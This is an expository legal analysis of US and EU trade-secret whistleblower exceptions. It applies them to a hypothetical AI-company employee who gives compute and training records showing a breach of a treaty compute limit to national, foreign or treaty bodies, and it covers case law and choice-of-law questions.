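# Whistleblower exceptions in trade-secret law and disclosures to foreign governments or treaty bodies

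## What trade-secret law protects and what its whistleblower exceptions do

Trade-secret law protects confidential business information against people who take, use or disclose it without the owner's consent. In the United States and the European Union, it also contains whistleblower exceptions, which remove liability for disclosing a secret in order to report wrongdoing. The two best known are the immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year. Neither text mentions foreign governments or international organisations, so whether either protects an AI developer's employee who gives confidential records to one is a matter of interpretation. The question would become pressing if states agreed on limits for AI that required verification.

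### Secrets, contracts and liability

Under US federal law, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and lasts only as long as it stays secret.

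*Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, applied this definition to AI. Algorithms, source code, design documents, the process of selecting and using training data, and knowledge gained in testing can all qualify as trade secrets. Parts of a model that its developer calls "open" can also qualify, because a company may publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but keep the data, code and methods behind them secret.

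Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret without the owner's consent in a way the law forbids. Plenty of conduct that harms the owner is lawful. A competitor, for instance, may work out the same method independently. In Villasenor's example, an engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms for one employer may not take those algorithms when leaving, but may use the general skill and experience gained there to write new ones for somebody else.

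Most employees who handle such material have also signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise to keep their employer's information confidential. The agreement helps the employer show that it took reasonable measures. It also gives the employer a separate claim for breach of contract, which often covers information that would not qualify as a trade secret. An exception in trade-secret law does not automatically defeat that claim.

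The owner of a misappropriated trade secret can bring a civil suit, typically for damages or for an order to stop using the secret and return it. The government can also prosecute misappropriation as a crime, punishable by a fine or prison. In the United States, trade-secret theft has been a federal crime since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, but owners could not sue under federal law until Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016. Nearly every US state also has its own civil statute, based on a common model law, so one disclosure can lead to claims under both federal and state law.

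Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, stealing trade secrets carries a longer maximum prison term when the offender intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. This offense, called economic espionage, carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, while ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years. The EU directive deals only with civil claims and leaves criminal law to the member states.

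### Why secrecy law needs an exception

Evidence of wrongdoing inside a company is usually in documents the company keeps confidential. If trade-secret law had no exception for whistleblowers, the people best placed to report a violation would also be the most exposed to a lawsuit for reporting it, and a company could use a law meant to protect its investment in research to hide its own violations.

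Villasenor, who argued that trade secrets are central to American leadership in AI, also told the subcommittee that companies should not use them to sidestep liability. His remedy was the protective order, by which a judge lets outside experts examine source code while it remains a trade secret. This works well once a lawsuit exists, but it does little at the earlier stage, when nobody outside the company knows there is anything to sue about.

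There is a case for keeping the exception narrow, however, because a secret that becomes public is lost for good, and every additional copy makes that more likely. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have required developers to report the location and computing power of their large computing clusters, along with the measures protecting certain models' weights. Villasenor warned that a government database of these reports would immediately have become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers. He added that policymakers outside the United States may worry less than American ones about disclosure rules harming American companies' secrets. Both concerns apply to disclosures abroad, because the records would then be outside the company's control and beyond the reach of the courts best able to protect them.

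A legislature that wants people to be able to report wrongdoing, but wants trade secrets to stay otherwise protected, can limit who may receive a secret or the reasons for revealing it. The American and European exceptions differ mainly in which of these they limit.

### The US immunity and Article 5

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Such a disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

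Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires member states to ensure that courts dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It also has exceptions for freedom of expression and information, workers' disclosures to their representatives, and the protection of other legitimate interests recognised by law.

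The US text lists who may receive a disclosure, while the whistleblower clause of Article 5 specifies only the purpose a disclosure must serve. The officials and lawyers on the US list are trusted intermediaries, whom the law obliges to keep the secret. An employee can check the list before disclosing anything, which gives the US rule a certainty that the European one lacks. But even an employee with good reasons will find it hard to argue that the exception covers a recipient who is not on the list. Article 5 rules out no recipient in advance, not even a foreign ministry, but the employee may not find out whether the disclosure served the public interest until a judge decides.

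The two rules also differ in legal form, since one is an immunity and the other a defence. Under an immunity, the disclosure was never a wrong for which the owner could recover or the state could punish. With a defence, the owner first shows that there was a secret and that the employee disclosed it, and the employee must then prove the facts that excuse the disclosure. Even an employee with a good defence may spend years and a great deal of money before winning.

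The U.S. Code provides that an individual "shall not be held criminally or civilly liable", which is the language of immunity. Article 5 works more like a defence, because it applies once the owner has gone to court and provides for the claim to fail there. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a judge has to establish the facts under either rule if the employer disputes why the employee disclosed the records or whether the disclosure was confidential.

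### Four kinds of recipient

Because the American rule turns on the recipient, it helps to separate four kinds.

A *national authority* is a public body of the state whose law the court is applying. In the United States this could be the Department of Justice or a state attorney general. In an EU member state it could be a competent authority, meaning one the state has designated to receive whistleblower reports.

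A *foreign government* is any other state, including its ministries, regulators and intelligence services. The term covers both a friendly regulator with strict confidentiality rules and a hostile intelligence service, although giving them the same file would have very different consequences.

An *EU institution*, such as the European Commission, fits neither description. States created it by treaty, but it makes and enforces law inside those states. The Commission's AI Office, for example, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Such an institution is part of the local legal system in Dublin but an unusual foreign public body from the perspective of San Francisco.

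A *treaty body* is an organisation or secretariat that states set up under a treaty, for example to check compliance. One is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants. Treaty bodies may have their own confidentiality rules, but they are usually immune from national courts, so a company could find it difficult to enforce an order for the return of its records.

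### International AI bodies at the end of 2026

AI has no equivalent of the chemical weapons inspectors. The United Nations has two bodies on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres described to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence. Neither role, as Guterres described them, involves inspecting a developer or receiving an employee's report. He said countries should use the two bodies to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, among other things.

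A day earlier, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had made a more ambitious but nonbinding request to member states. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking them to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. The UN's own news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quoted a softer version from the same day, which asked states only to "begin discussions" on the framework.

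The proposed framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A body with those tasks would be an obvious place for insiders to take evidence, but none of these reports mentions a channel or legal protection for them. The framework's prospects are also uncertain. The Express Tribune described international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

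The Paris Call for AI Security is a political declaration of principles rather than a treaty. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it.

The nearest thing to a treaty body comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed signatures from the EU and 20 states, including the United States. Only the EU had ratified the convention; the Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. Ireland has not signed separately, but the EU's declaration applies the convention, within the limits of EU powers, to the territory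 that the EU treaties cover.

The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe's text (2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, since the EU is not a member state. Only one ratification was on record in late October, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

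If the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of states' representatives, could hold public hearings and make recommendations. Each party would have to report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. It would also have to establish or designate an independent mechanism to oversee compliance at home. The follow-up provisions do not give the conference power to enter a company's premises or demand its records, and they do not create a channel for reports from individuals.

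The convention would also be poorly suited to evidence about a training run. It mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions still apply to excluded research, including one that requires states to exchange relevant information about significant risks, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. However, this exchange takes place between governments and does not involve employees.

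### The running case

To see how the two exceptions would work for a treaty body, suppose that a group of states, including the United States and Ireland, has agreed to limit how much computation any developer may use in a single training run, and has set up a secretariat to check compliance.

An employee in the San Francisco office of a US developer has records showing that one of the company's training runs exceeded the limit. Some are training records, which include logs, configurations and reports that show how the company trained the model. Others are compute records, which show how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily. An expert can use these to calculate the size of the run. A colleague in the developer's Dublin office has the same records. Both employees obtained them in the ordinary course of their work and have signed nondisclosure agreements, and neither wants money. The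 company has not told anyone outside it that the run exceeded the limit.

Whether a recipient is foreign depends on the law a court applies, not on the employee's nationality, so the two countries' laws can classify the same office differently.

| Recipient | Under US law | Under Irish and EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Official at the US Department of Commerce | National authority | Foreign government |
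| Irish regulator | Foreign government | National authority |
| European Commission's AI Office | EU institution, outside the US legal system | EU institution, inside the Irish legal system |
| Secretariat of the supposed treaty | Treaty body | Treaty body |

This example deliberately leaves open whether the United States and Ireland have written the limit into their own law. Treaties ordinarily bind states, not companies. If Congress has enacted the limit, the San Francisco employee can point to a suspected violation of US law by the developer. If it has not, the run may put the United States in breach of the treaty without the company breaking any domestic rule, and the employee would find it harder to show the "suspected violation of law" that the US immunity requires. The Dublin colleague has a broader exception, because Article 5 covers misconduct and wrongdoing as well as illegal activity.

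## Whether training and compute records are trade secrets, and whose law governs them

The exceptions matter only if the employee's records are trade secrets. In the running case, some of the records are strong candidates for protection, but the few figures that would prove the breach are among the weaker candidates.

### The records under the US and EU definitions

The US definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers compilations of separate facts, and the value that comes from secrecy can be actual or potential. Until 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily ascertain it. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. For training records, the test is therefore most naturally whether rival developers know them or could readily ascertain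 them.

Article 2(1) of the European Union's directive defines a trade secret similarly. The information, as a whole or in the precise arrangement of its parts, must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

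Most AI developers should have little trouble meeting the last condition. In *Dmarcian, Inc. v. Dmarcian Europe BV* (2023), a case about email-security software, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted source code and a customer database as likely trade secrets. The company had restricted access to the code and made employees sign confidentiality agreements.

A chip count is harder to protect. Developers sometimes announce the size of a computing cluster, and outsiders may be able to estimate it from building permits and power contracts. Neither law protects a number that has been announced or can be estimated this way. But outsiders usually cannot work out how many of those chips a particular run used, and that number would help a rival judge how much the developer is spending on its next model. Utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a run achieves, also has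 some value, although learning that the figure was 40% would show a rival only that this level is possible, without revealing how to reach it.

Run logs more plausibly qualify as trade secrets, since they record settings, failures and fixes that took the company a great deal of computing time to discover. The Ninth Circuit considered similar information in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a dispute between two makers of components for chip-making equipment. Comet's expert testified that performance test data, which departing engineers had taken to XP, was "the key" to choosing the right parts.

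Architecture files, which describe the model's design, have an even stronger claim to trade-secret protection, unless the company has published the model's weights and others can read the design from them. US prosecutors treated Google's files on AI chips and data centres as trade secrets in the Linwei Ding case. The claim for safety-test results depends on what they reveal. A rival could use the test methods or a list of ways to defeat the model's safeguards, but a bare statement that the model failed a test may do little more than embarrass its developer.

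According to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for criminal juries, facts that an employee has memorised at work may be trade secrets. Both laws can also protect a combination of public facts that nobody outside the company has put together.

### Whether evidence of a breach can be a secret

Neither definition depends on whether the information shows lawful conduct. A company can therefore argue that a log remains a trade secret even if it records an illegal training run, because the settings in it are just as useful to a rival. The exceptions support this reading. The US immunity applies to "the disclosure of a trade secret" to report a suspected violation, and Article 5 applies to disclosures of trade secrets that reveal wrongdoing. Both provisions would be almost unnecessary if evidence of wrongdoing could never be a trade secret.

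The argument against protection is that a company hiding a breach of the compute limit benefits mainly from the regulator's ignorance of it, rather than its rivals'. Avoiding a penalty is hardly the kind of advantage that trade-secret law exists to protect. Recital 14, in the preamble to the European Union's directive, also refers to a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and it is difficult to see how concealing an offence could be one. However, the same recital treats information as commercially valuable if its disclosure would harm the company's financial interests or ability to compete, and disclosing evidence of a breach could easily harm both.

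The argument about value is more persuasive for the fact that a company broke the limit than for the files that show it. Keeping a run of more than 10²⁶ operations secret protects the company mostly from enforcement, but a configuration file from that run would be valuable to a rival even if there were no limit. A court would probably accept the file as a trade secret, so the employee would have to rely on an exception.

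### Who must prove that the records are secret

In a civil suit under the federal Act, the company must prove that its information meets the definition of a trade secret. In *Comet*, three senior engineers left Comet for XP in 2018 with thousands of confidential files. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, and the trial judge added a permanent injunction and over $17 million in attorney fees. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the alleged secrets were readily ascertainable. The burden was on Comet to prove that they were not.

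Comet replied that it had proved the information valuable, so the information was not readily ascertainable. The majority disagreed because information can be useful without being secret. It added that the test is whether another expert could have learned the information by proper means, regardless of what the defendant actually did. An employee who copied a chip count from an internal dashboard could therefore argue that an outsider could have worked it out from public records, and the company would have to show that an outsider could not.

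California's statute is less favourable to the employee. The defendant must prove that the information was readily ascertainable, and must actually have learned it from the lawful sources that made it so. The San Francisco employee learned the figures at work, so would probably fail this test. The mistake in *Comet* arose from the same difference, because Comet dropped its California claims during the trial but the judge kept an instruction written for those claims.

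The dissenting judge agreed that the instruction was wrong but thought the error was harmless because the evidence was so strong. In September 2026 Comet sent the Ninth Circuit's opinion to the Supreme Court with a request for more time, so the ruling may not be final.

The company must also identify what it claims as secret. In *Comet*, the company had grouped a large library of files under a few broad headings, and the court could not tell which of the claimed development costs related to protected information. In *Shenzhen Senior Technology Material Co Ltd v Celgard, LLC*, a case under the UK rules that implement the EU directive, the English Court of Appeal quoted an earlier judge's warning that companies can use such claims to harass competitors and former employees, and so must give full particulars. American courts may accept less detail at the start of a case. Chambers' *Trade Secrets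 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites a 2025 decision that found a description of "detailed multi-step strategies" specific enough. A developer that claimed all its "training records" would invite an objection, but one that listed the run logs and utilisation figures for a named run probably would not.

### Calculating the size of the run

Suppose that the treaty limit is 10²⁶ operations. The records show that the run used 50,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

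50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations

The run exceeded the limit by about 56%. Of these figures, only the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation have to come from the company. The manufacturer publishes the chip's maximum speed, but the recipient has to know which chip and number format the company used.

The three figures need not be exact. If only one were lower, the run would still exceed the limit at any utilisation above about 26%, after 58 days, or with about 32,200 chips. To dispute the result, the company would have to show that the true figures were much lower, or that the chips were used for several separate runs.

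An expert could also estimate the total from the model's design, but this would reveal the model's size and the amount of training data to the recipient, neither of which appears in the first calculation. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 26 trillion tokens, would need the same 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations.

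| Record | What it adds to the proof | What it would tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips on the run | A necessary figure | How much the developer is investing |
| Start and end times | A necessary figure | How fast the developer is working |
| Average utilisation | A necessary figure | A target for its own engineers |
| Full run logs | Confirmation of the three figures | Settings, failures and fixes |
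| Architecture files and source code | Nothing, if the three figures are available | The design of the model |
| Safety-test results | Nothing about the size of the run | Test methods and known weaknesses |

Run logs are the difficult case because a recipient will want evidence that three numbers in an email are genuine, but the logs can also reveal training settings. An extract from the system that assigns chips to jobs might be enough, because it can show which chips were used and when without including those settings. The choice matters legally as well as commercially because the employee needs an exception for every secret in the file. An employee who adds the architecture files has to explain how they helped to report a breach that the other figures already proved.

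### When US law reaches a disclosure abroad

US statutes ordinarily apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, as it did for trade secrets. Section 1837 of the U.S. Code extends federal trade-secret law to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or American organisation, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Congress wrote the section in 1996 for criminal cases, and the Department of Justice's *Extraterritoriality*, an archived manual for prosecutors, applies it to both economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft.

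In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications*, the Seventh Circuit (2024) held that section 1837 covers private lawsuits too. Former Motorola employees had taken secrets to Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, which promoted products containing them at American trade shows. The court ruled that the act in the United States need not itself be a violation or have caused the foreign sales for which the owner seeks damages. Once there is such an act, the owner can recover for the whole offence, wherever the rest of it happened. The court left in place $135.8 million in compensation based on Hytera's profits. In a criminal case over the same theft, a federal judge fined Hytera in March 2026 (Bott, *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets*, 2026).

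The *dmarcian* litigation is closer to the position of the Dublin colleague. An American company accused its Dutch partner of using the American company's source code to compete with it. The Dutch company answered that it had received the secrets under an agreement made in the Netherlands. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit held that retrieving them from servers in North Carolina was enough for the Act to apply. The court reached the same result in a second appeal, *dmarcian, Inc. v. DMARC Advisor BV*, and said the Act applies globally once an act furthering the misappropriation has occurred in the United States. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Dmarcian, Inc. v. DMARC Advisor BV* (2026) dates that opinion to 10 July 2026. Both rulings concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that the American company was likely to win.

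An Irish citizen who never leaves Dublin could therefore come under US law by downloading run logs from a server in California. Receiving them from the San Francisco office might also be enough. *Courts Continue to Find the Federal Trade Secrets Act Reaches Extraterritorial Conduct*, a client alert from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a case in which a former employee's receipt of secrets from the United States satisfied section 1837. The server's location would not matter if the person in Dublin were a US citizen. If they had no such status and the records never left Irish systems, the company would have to find some other act in the United States for the law to apply.

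This broad reading has critics. *Hyter-ritoriality* (Clifner 2026) argues that the Seventh Circuit was wrong to equate "offense" with "misappropriation", and that "offense" should refer to improper acquisition. That would make it harder to apply US law to a Dublin employee who obtained the records properly and only later disclosed them. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) criticizes the ruling as inconsistent with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. The Fourth Circuit remarked in 2026 that *dmarcian* would be "a different lawsuit" if the Dutch company had neither obtained the secrets in the United States nor used them to seek customers there. An employee who reports to a treaty body seeks no customers, but the 2023 ruling treated retrieval from American servers as sufficient by itself.

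Even if US law covers the disclosure, an American court separately needs jurisdiction over the person who made it. An employee who lives in Ireland and has few links with the United States may have a good objection to jurisdiction.

### Which law an Irish court would apply

If the company sues in Dublin instead, the Irish court must first decide which country's law governs the claim. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II, contains the rules for making that decision when a claim does not arise from a contract. It has no rule specifically for trade secrets, but three of its articles could apply.

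Under Article 4, the general rule, courts apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. If both parties habitually live or are based in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from either rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, for instance through an existing contract. Under Article 6, on unfair competition, courts apply the law of the country whose market the conduct affects, but Article 4 applies if the conduct affects only one competitor. Under Article 8, on intellectual property, courts apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection.

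Lawyers disagree about which article of the Rome II regulation covers trade-secret claims. In the German chapter of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), Nägele, Apel and colleagues described three competing opinions and could not predict which would prevail. In *Trade secrets and the Rome II regulation* (2008), Wadlow classed trade-secret claims as unfair competition but expected the ordinary tort rules to apply in practice. EAPIL's *Ohly on Jurisdiction and Choice of Law in Trade Secrets Cases* (2022) reports that Ansgar Ohly, a law professor in Munich, rejected the rules for both unfair competition and intellectual property and called for a special solution. The question is difficult partly because acquiring, disclosing and using a secret are separate wrongs, which may happen in different countries.

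Who brings the claim may matter more to the Dublin colleague than this debate. If the colleague's employer is an Irish subsidiary and it sues, Article 4 points to Irish law because both parties are based in Ireland. If the American parent sues, American law could apply, because one of the German opinions would place the damage at the owner's registered office or the affected part of its business. The colleague could reply that the employment relationship ties the case more closely to Ireland. That seems the better argument, because the duty of secrecy comes from a job in Dublin and a report to a treaty secretariat does not obviously affect any market. Under Article 8, the place of disclosure could matter more, so handing over the records in Vienna might bring in Austrian law.

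### One disclosure under several laws

Courts in different countries can reach different answers under these rules. In *dmarcian*, the Dutch company sued in the Netherlands while its American partner sued in North Carolina. A Rotterdam court ordered the American company to restore the Dutch company's access to the servers. The North Carolina court later restricted what the Dutch company could do with the American company's software and brand, and the Fourth Circuit saw no need to wait for the Dutch courts to settle the status of the partners' agreement.

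The exceptions are limited in the same way. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives immunity from liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", which does not include Irish law. Article 5 concerns courts in EU member states and does not bind American judges.

Suppose the Dublin colleague downloads the records from California and gives them to the treaty secretariat. An Irish court might rely on Article 5 to dismiss the company's claim. The company could still sue in California, where a judge with jurisdiction over the colleague would consider whether the US immunity covers a disclosure to that secretariat. If the colleague instead reported to the US Department of Commerce, the US immunity might apply, but the colleague would also need a defence under Irish law if the company sued in Dublin and Irish law governed the claim.

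## The US immunity: its terms, its origin and its record in court

An employee in San Francisco who takes the compute records to the US Department of Commerce is making the kind of report Congress had in mind when it wrote section 1833(b). The employee must still meet several conditions, and federal trial judges have disagreed about how early in a lawsuit an employee can show that those conditions are met.

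### From the 1996 exception to the 2016 immunity

As passed in 1996, the Economic Espionage Act did not prohibit reporting a suspected violation of law to a federal, state or local governmental entity with "lawful authority" over that violation, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. But this exception did not protect against the civil claims that companies brought under state law.

Against those claims, whistleblowers had to rely on a public-policy exception that judges applied case by case. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the outcome could depend on the kind of information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the employee had obtained the documents. He added that some courts also made employees show that they had handed over only relevant material. An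 employee would need a lawyer to judge whether the exception applied, but could be sued for showing the lawyer the documents.

In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), Menell proposed an exception for sealed disclosures to a trusted intermediary. Law enforcement can get the evidence it needs without the public or the company's rivals seeing it, so a confidential report to an official or lawyer does the trade secret's owner little commercial harm. Similarly, under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who alleges fraud against the government files the complaint under seal and gives the government the evidence. The defendant does not learn of the case while the government investigates.

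Congressional staff working on the Defend Trade Secrets Act noticed an earlier draft of Menell's article. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley sponsored the resulting amendment, which the Senate Judiciary Committee supported unanimously in January 2016. The Act passed the Senate by 87 to 0 and the House by 410 to 2, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026), and President Obama signed it on 11 May 2016.

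| | 1996 exception | 2016 immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Liability it removes | Liability under the federal Act | Civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade-secret law |
| Permitted recipients | A US, state or local governmental entity with authority over the violation | Any federal, state or local official, or an attorney |
| Secrecy | No condition | The disclosure must be in confidence, or in a filing under seal |
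| Purpose | Reporting a suspected violation | Solely reporting or investigating a suspected violation (no purpose condition for sealed filings) |

The 2016 rule is much wider than the 1996 one, but it added two conditions. An employee may now lose the protection by reporting openly or for mixed reasons, both of which the 1996 wording allowed.

### The conditions for immunity

Section 1833(b) protects "an individual", so a union or campaign group that passed on the records could not rely on it. The individual does not have to work for the company that owns the secret, so an outside auditor or a contractor in a data centre can qualify.

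The immunity covers "any Federal or State trade secret law", which includes the offence of economic espionage, but it applies only to disclosing a secret, not to acquiring or using one. An employee who gave the run logs to the Department of Commerce and later used them to improve a rival's training runs would have immunity only for the disclosure to the Department.

The employee must make the disclosure "in confidence". The section does not define this phrase, but it most naturally means that both sides expect the recipient to keep the information secret. A comment on an agency's public website or testimony at an open hearing would not meet this condition.

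The recipient must be an official or an attorney. Since 2016 the official has not needed authority over the violation, so the employee does not have to work out which department enforces the compute limit. The disclosure may also reach the official "indirectly", for example through a lawyer. Using a journalist would be riskier, because giving the journalist the records is itself a disclosure to someone who is neither an official nor an attorney.

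The attorney apparently need not represent the employee. The rule on retaliation suits refers to "the attorney of the individual", but the main immunity refers only to "an attorney", so it should cover a consultation with a lawyer who then declines the case. The section defines neither "attorney" nor "government official", so it is arguable whether the terms include foreign attorneys and officials.

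The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Employees often have other motives for reporting, such as anger at a manager or hope of a reward, and any of these could defeat the immunity if "solely" refers to motive. But the word can also refer to what the disclosure was for, so a resentful employee who gave the records only to an official would still qualify. Menell's theory supports this more generous reading, because the employee's feelings about the company don't affect how safe the secret is with the official.

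The employee needs only to suspect a violation, and the section does not require the suspicion to be reasonable. The records in the running case would easily support a suspicion, as long as Congress had made the treaty limit binding on companies.

The immunity does not cover disclosures about conduct that is harmful but legal. David Levine, a law professor who opposed the Act, criticised this gap before the Act passed, in *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers*, a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker. His example was the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies in which much of the scandal concerned legal conduct. An employee of an AI company who thinks that a lawful training run is dangerous would have no immunity for giving the government trade secrets to prove it.

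Levine also objected that the immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, which are often the first and only way the public learns what a company or government is doing. The exclusion fits Menell's theory, because journalists have no comparable legal duty to keep the secret and usually want to publish it. But Levine pointed out that a confidential report achieves something only if officials want the information and act on it. Menell's article discusses the related problem of untrustworthy intermediaries. Both concerns could arise under a compute treaty, because a government that had promised other states to enforce the limit might prefer not to learn that its leading developer had broken it.

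### Sealed filings, retaliation suits and notice

An employee may also disclose a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed under seal "in a lawsuit or other proceeding". For these filings, the section does not restrict the employee's purpose or require a suspected violation of law, so the employee avoids arguments about motive. However, the employee needs a proceeding in which to file.

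People who sue an employer for retaliating against them because they reported a suspected violation may also give the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file every document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order. The section does not itself prohibit retaliation, so an employee who loses a job must sue under another law.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information. A reference to a company policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. The duty applies to contracts made or updated after 11 May 2016.

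An employer that does not notify an employee of the immunity cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or attorney fees from that employee under the federal Act. A federal court in Michigan applied this penalty in 2017 in *Xoran Holdings LLC v. Luick*, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*. The employer can still claim ordinary damages and an injunction. The penalty provision does not mention exemplary damages or fees under state law.

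### Whether the immunity can stop a lawsuit early

The first reported ruling came in December 2016, in *Unum Group v. Loftus*. Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985. In September 2016 one of the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Later that week he took boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but kept the documents, and his lawyer told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries into its business. Unum sued him in federal court in Massachusetts.

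Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade-secret claims because he had given the documents to his lawyer to report and investigate a violation of law. The judge refused. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), the court treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true, and Unum had no reason to describe Loftus as a whistleblower in its complaint. The judge could not tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or what else he might do with them. Loftus had also not filed a lawsuit of his own that would have explained why he needed them.

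Menell argued that the court had misunderstood the section. He wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Congress granted an immunity because the cost of defending a lawsuit can deter a whistleblower who would eventually win. He compared it to qualified immunity, which protects police officers and other officials from lawsuits as well as damages. Under the court's approach, a company could force any whistleblower to defend a lawsuit just by disputing their motive. Menell proposed that an employee first swear that they disclosed the information in confidence, only to an official or attorney, and only for a permitted purpose. The company would then have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary or lose its claim.

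The wording partly supports each side. Congress used the word "immunity" in both the section's heading and the rule on notice, but the section provides that an individual shall not be "held" liable, which describes how a lawsuit ends, not whether it can begin. Menell has the better argument about purpose. The weakness of his procedure is that a company may not know where its documents went and may be unable to find out without discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

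*Christian v. Lannett Co.* was the first case in which an employee won on the immunity, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018). Wendy Christian was suing Lannett, her former employer, for sex and disability discrimination. During discovery she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had kept and given to her lawyers. Lannett counterclaimed, alleging that she had disclosed its trade secrets to her lawyers and her husband. The alleged disclosure to her husband took place in 2013, before the Act existed. A federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered the disclosure to her lawyers and dismissed the federal trade-secret claim in March 2018.

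The two rulings can be reconciled because Christian had already sued, so the judge could see which violations she was alleging, while Loftus was only considering a case. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggested that Loftus might have done better by filing an answer, with his own account of the facts, before asking for judgment. That would have helped only if Unum did not dispute his account. The firm also saw *Christian* as a sign that courts might apply the immunity broadly, because the judge had counted an ordinary discrimination case as a suspected violation of law. But Christian gave her lawyers the documents under a court's discovery order, which the AI employee would not have.

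IPWatchdog concluded that companies should sue first. A company that does so decides which facts are in the complaint. In the four cases IPWatchdog compared, the only employee whose immunity succeeded at the outset was Christian, who had sued before her employer did.

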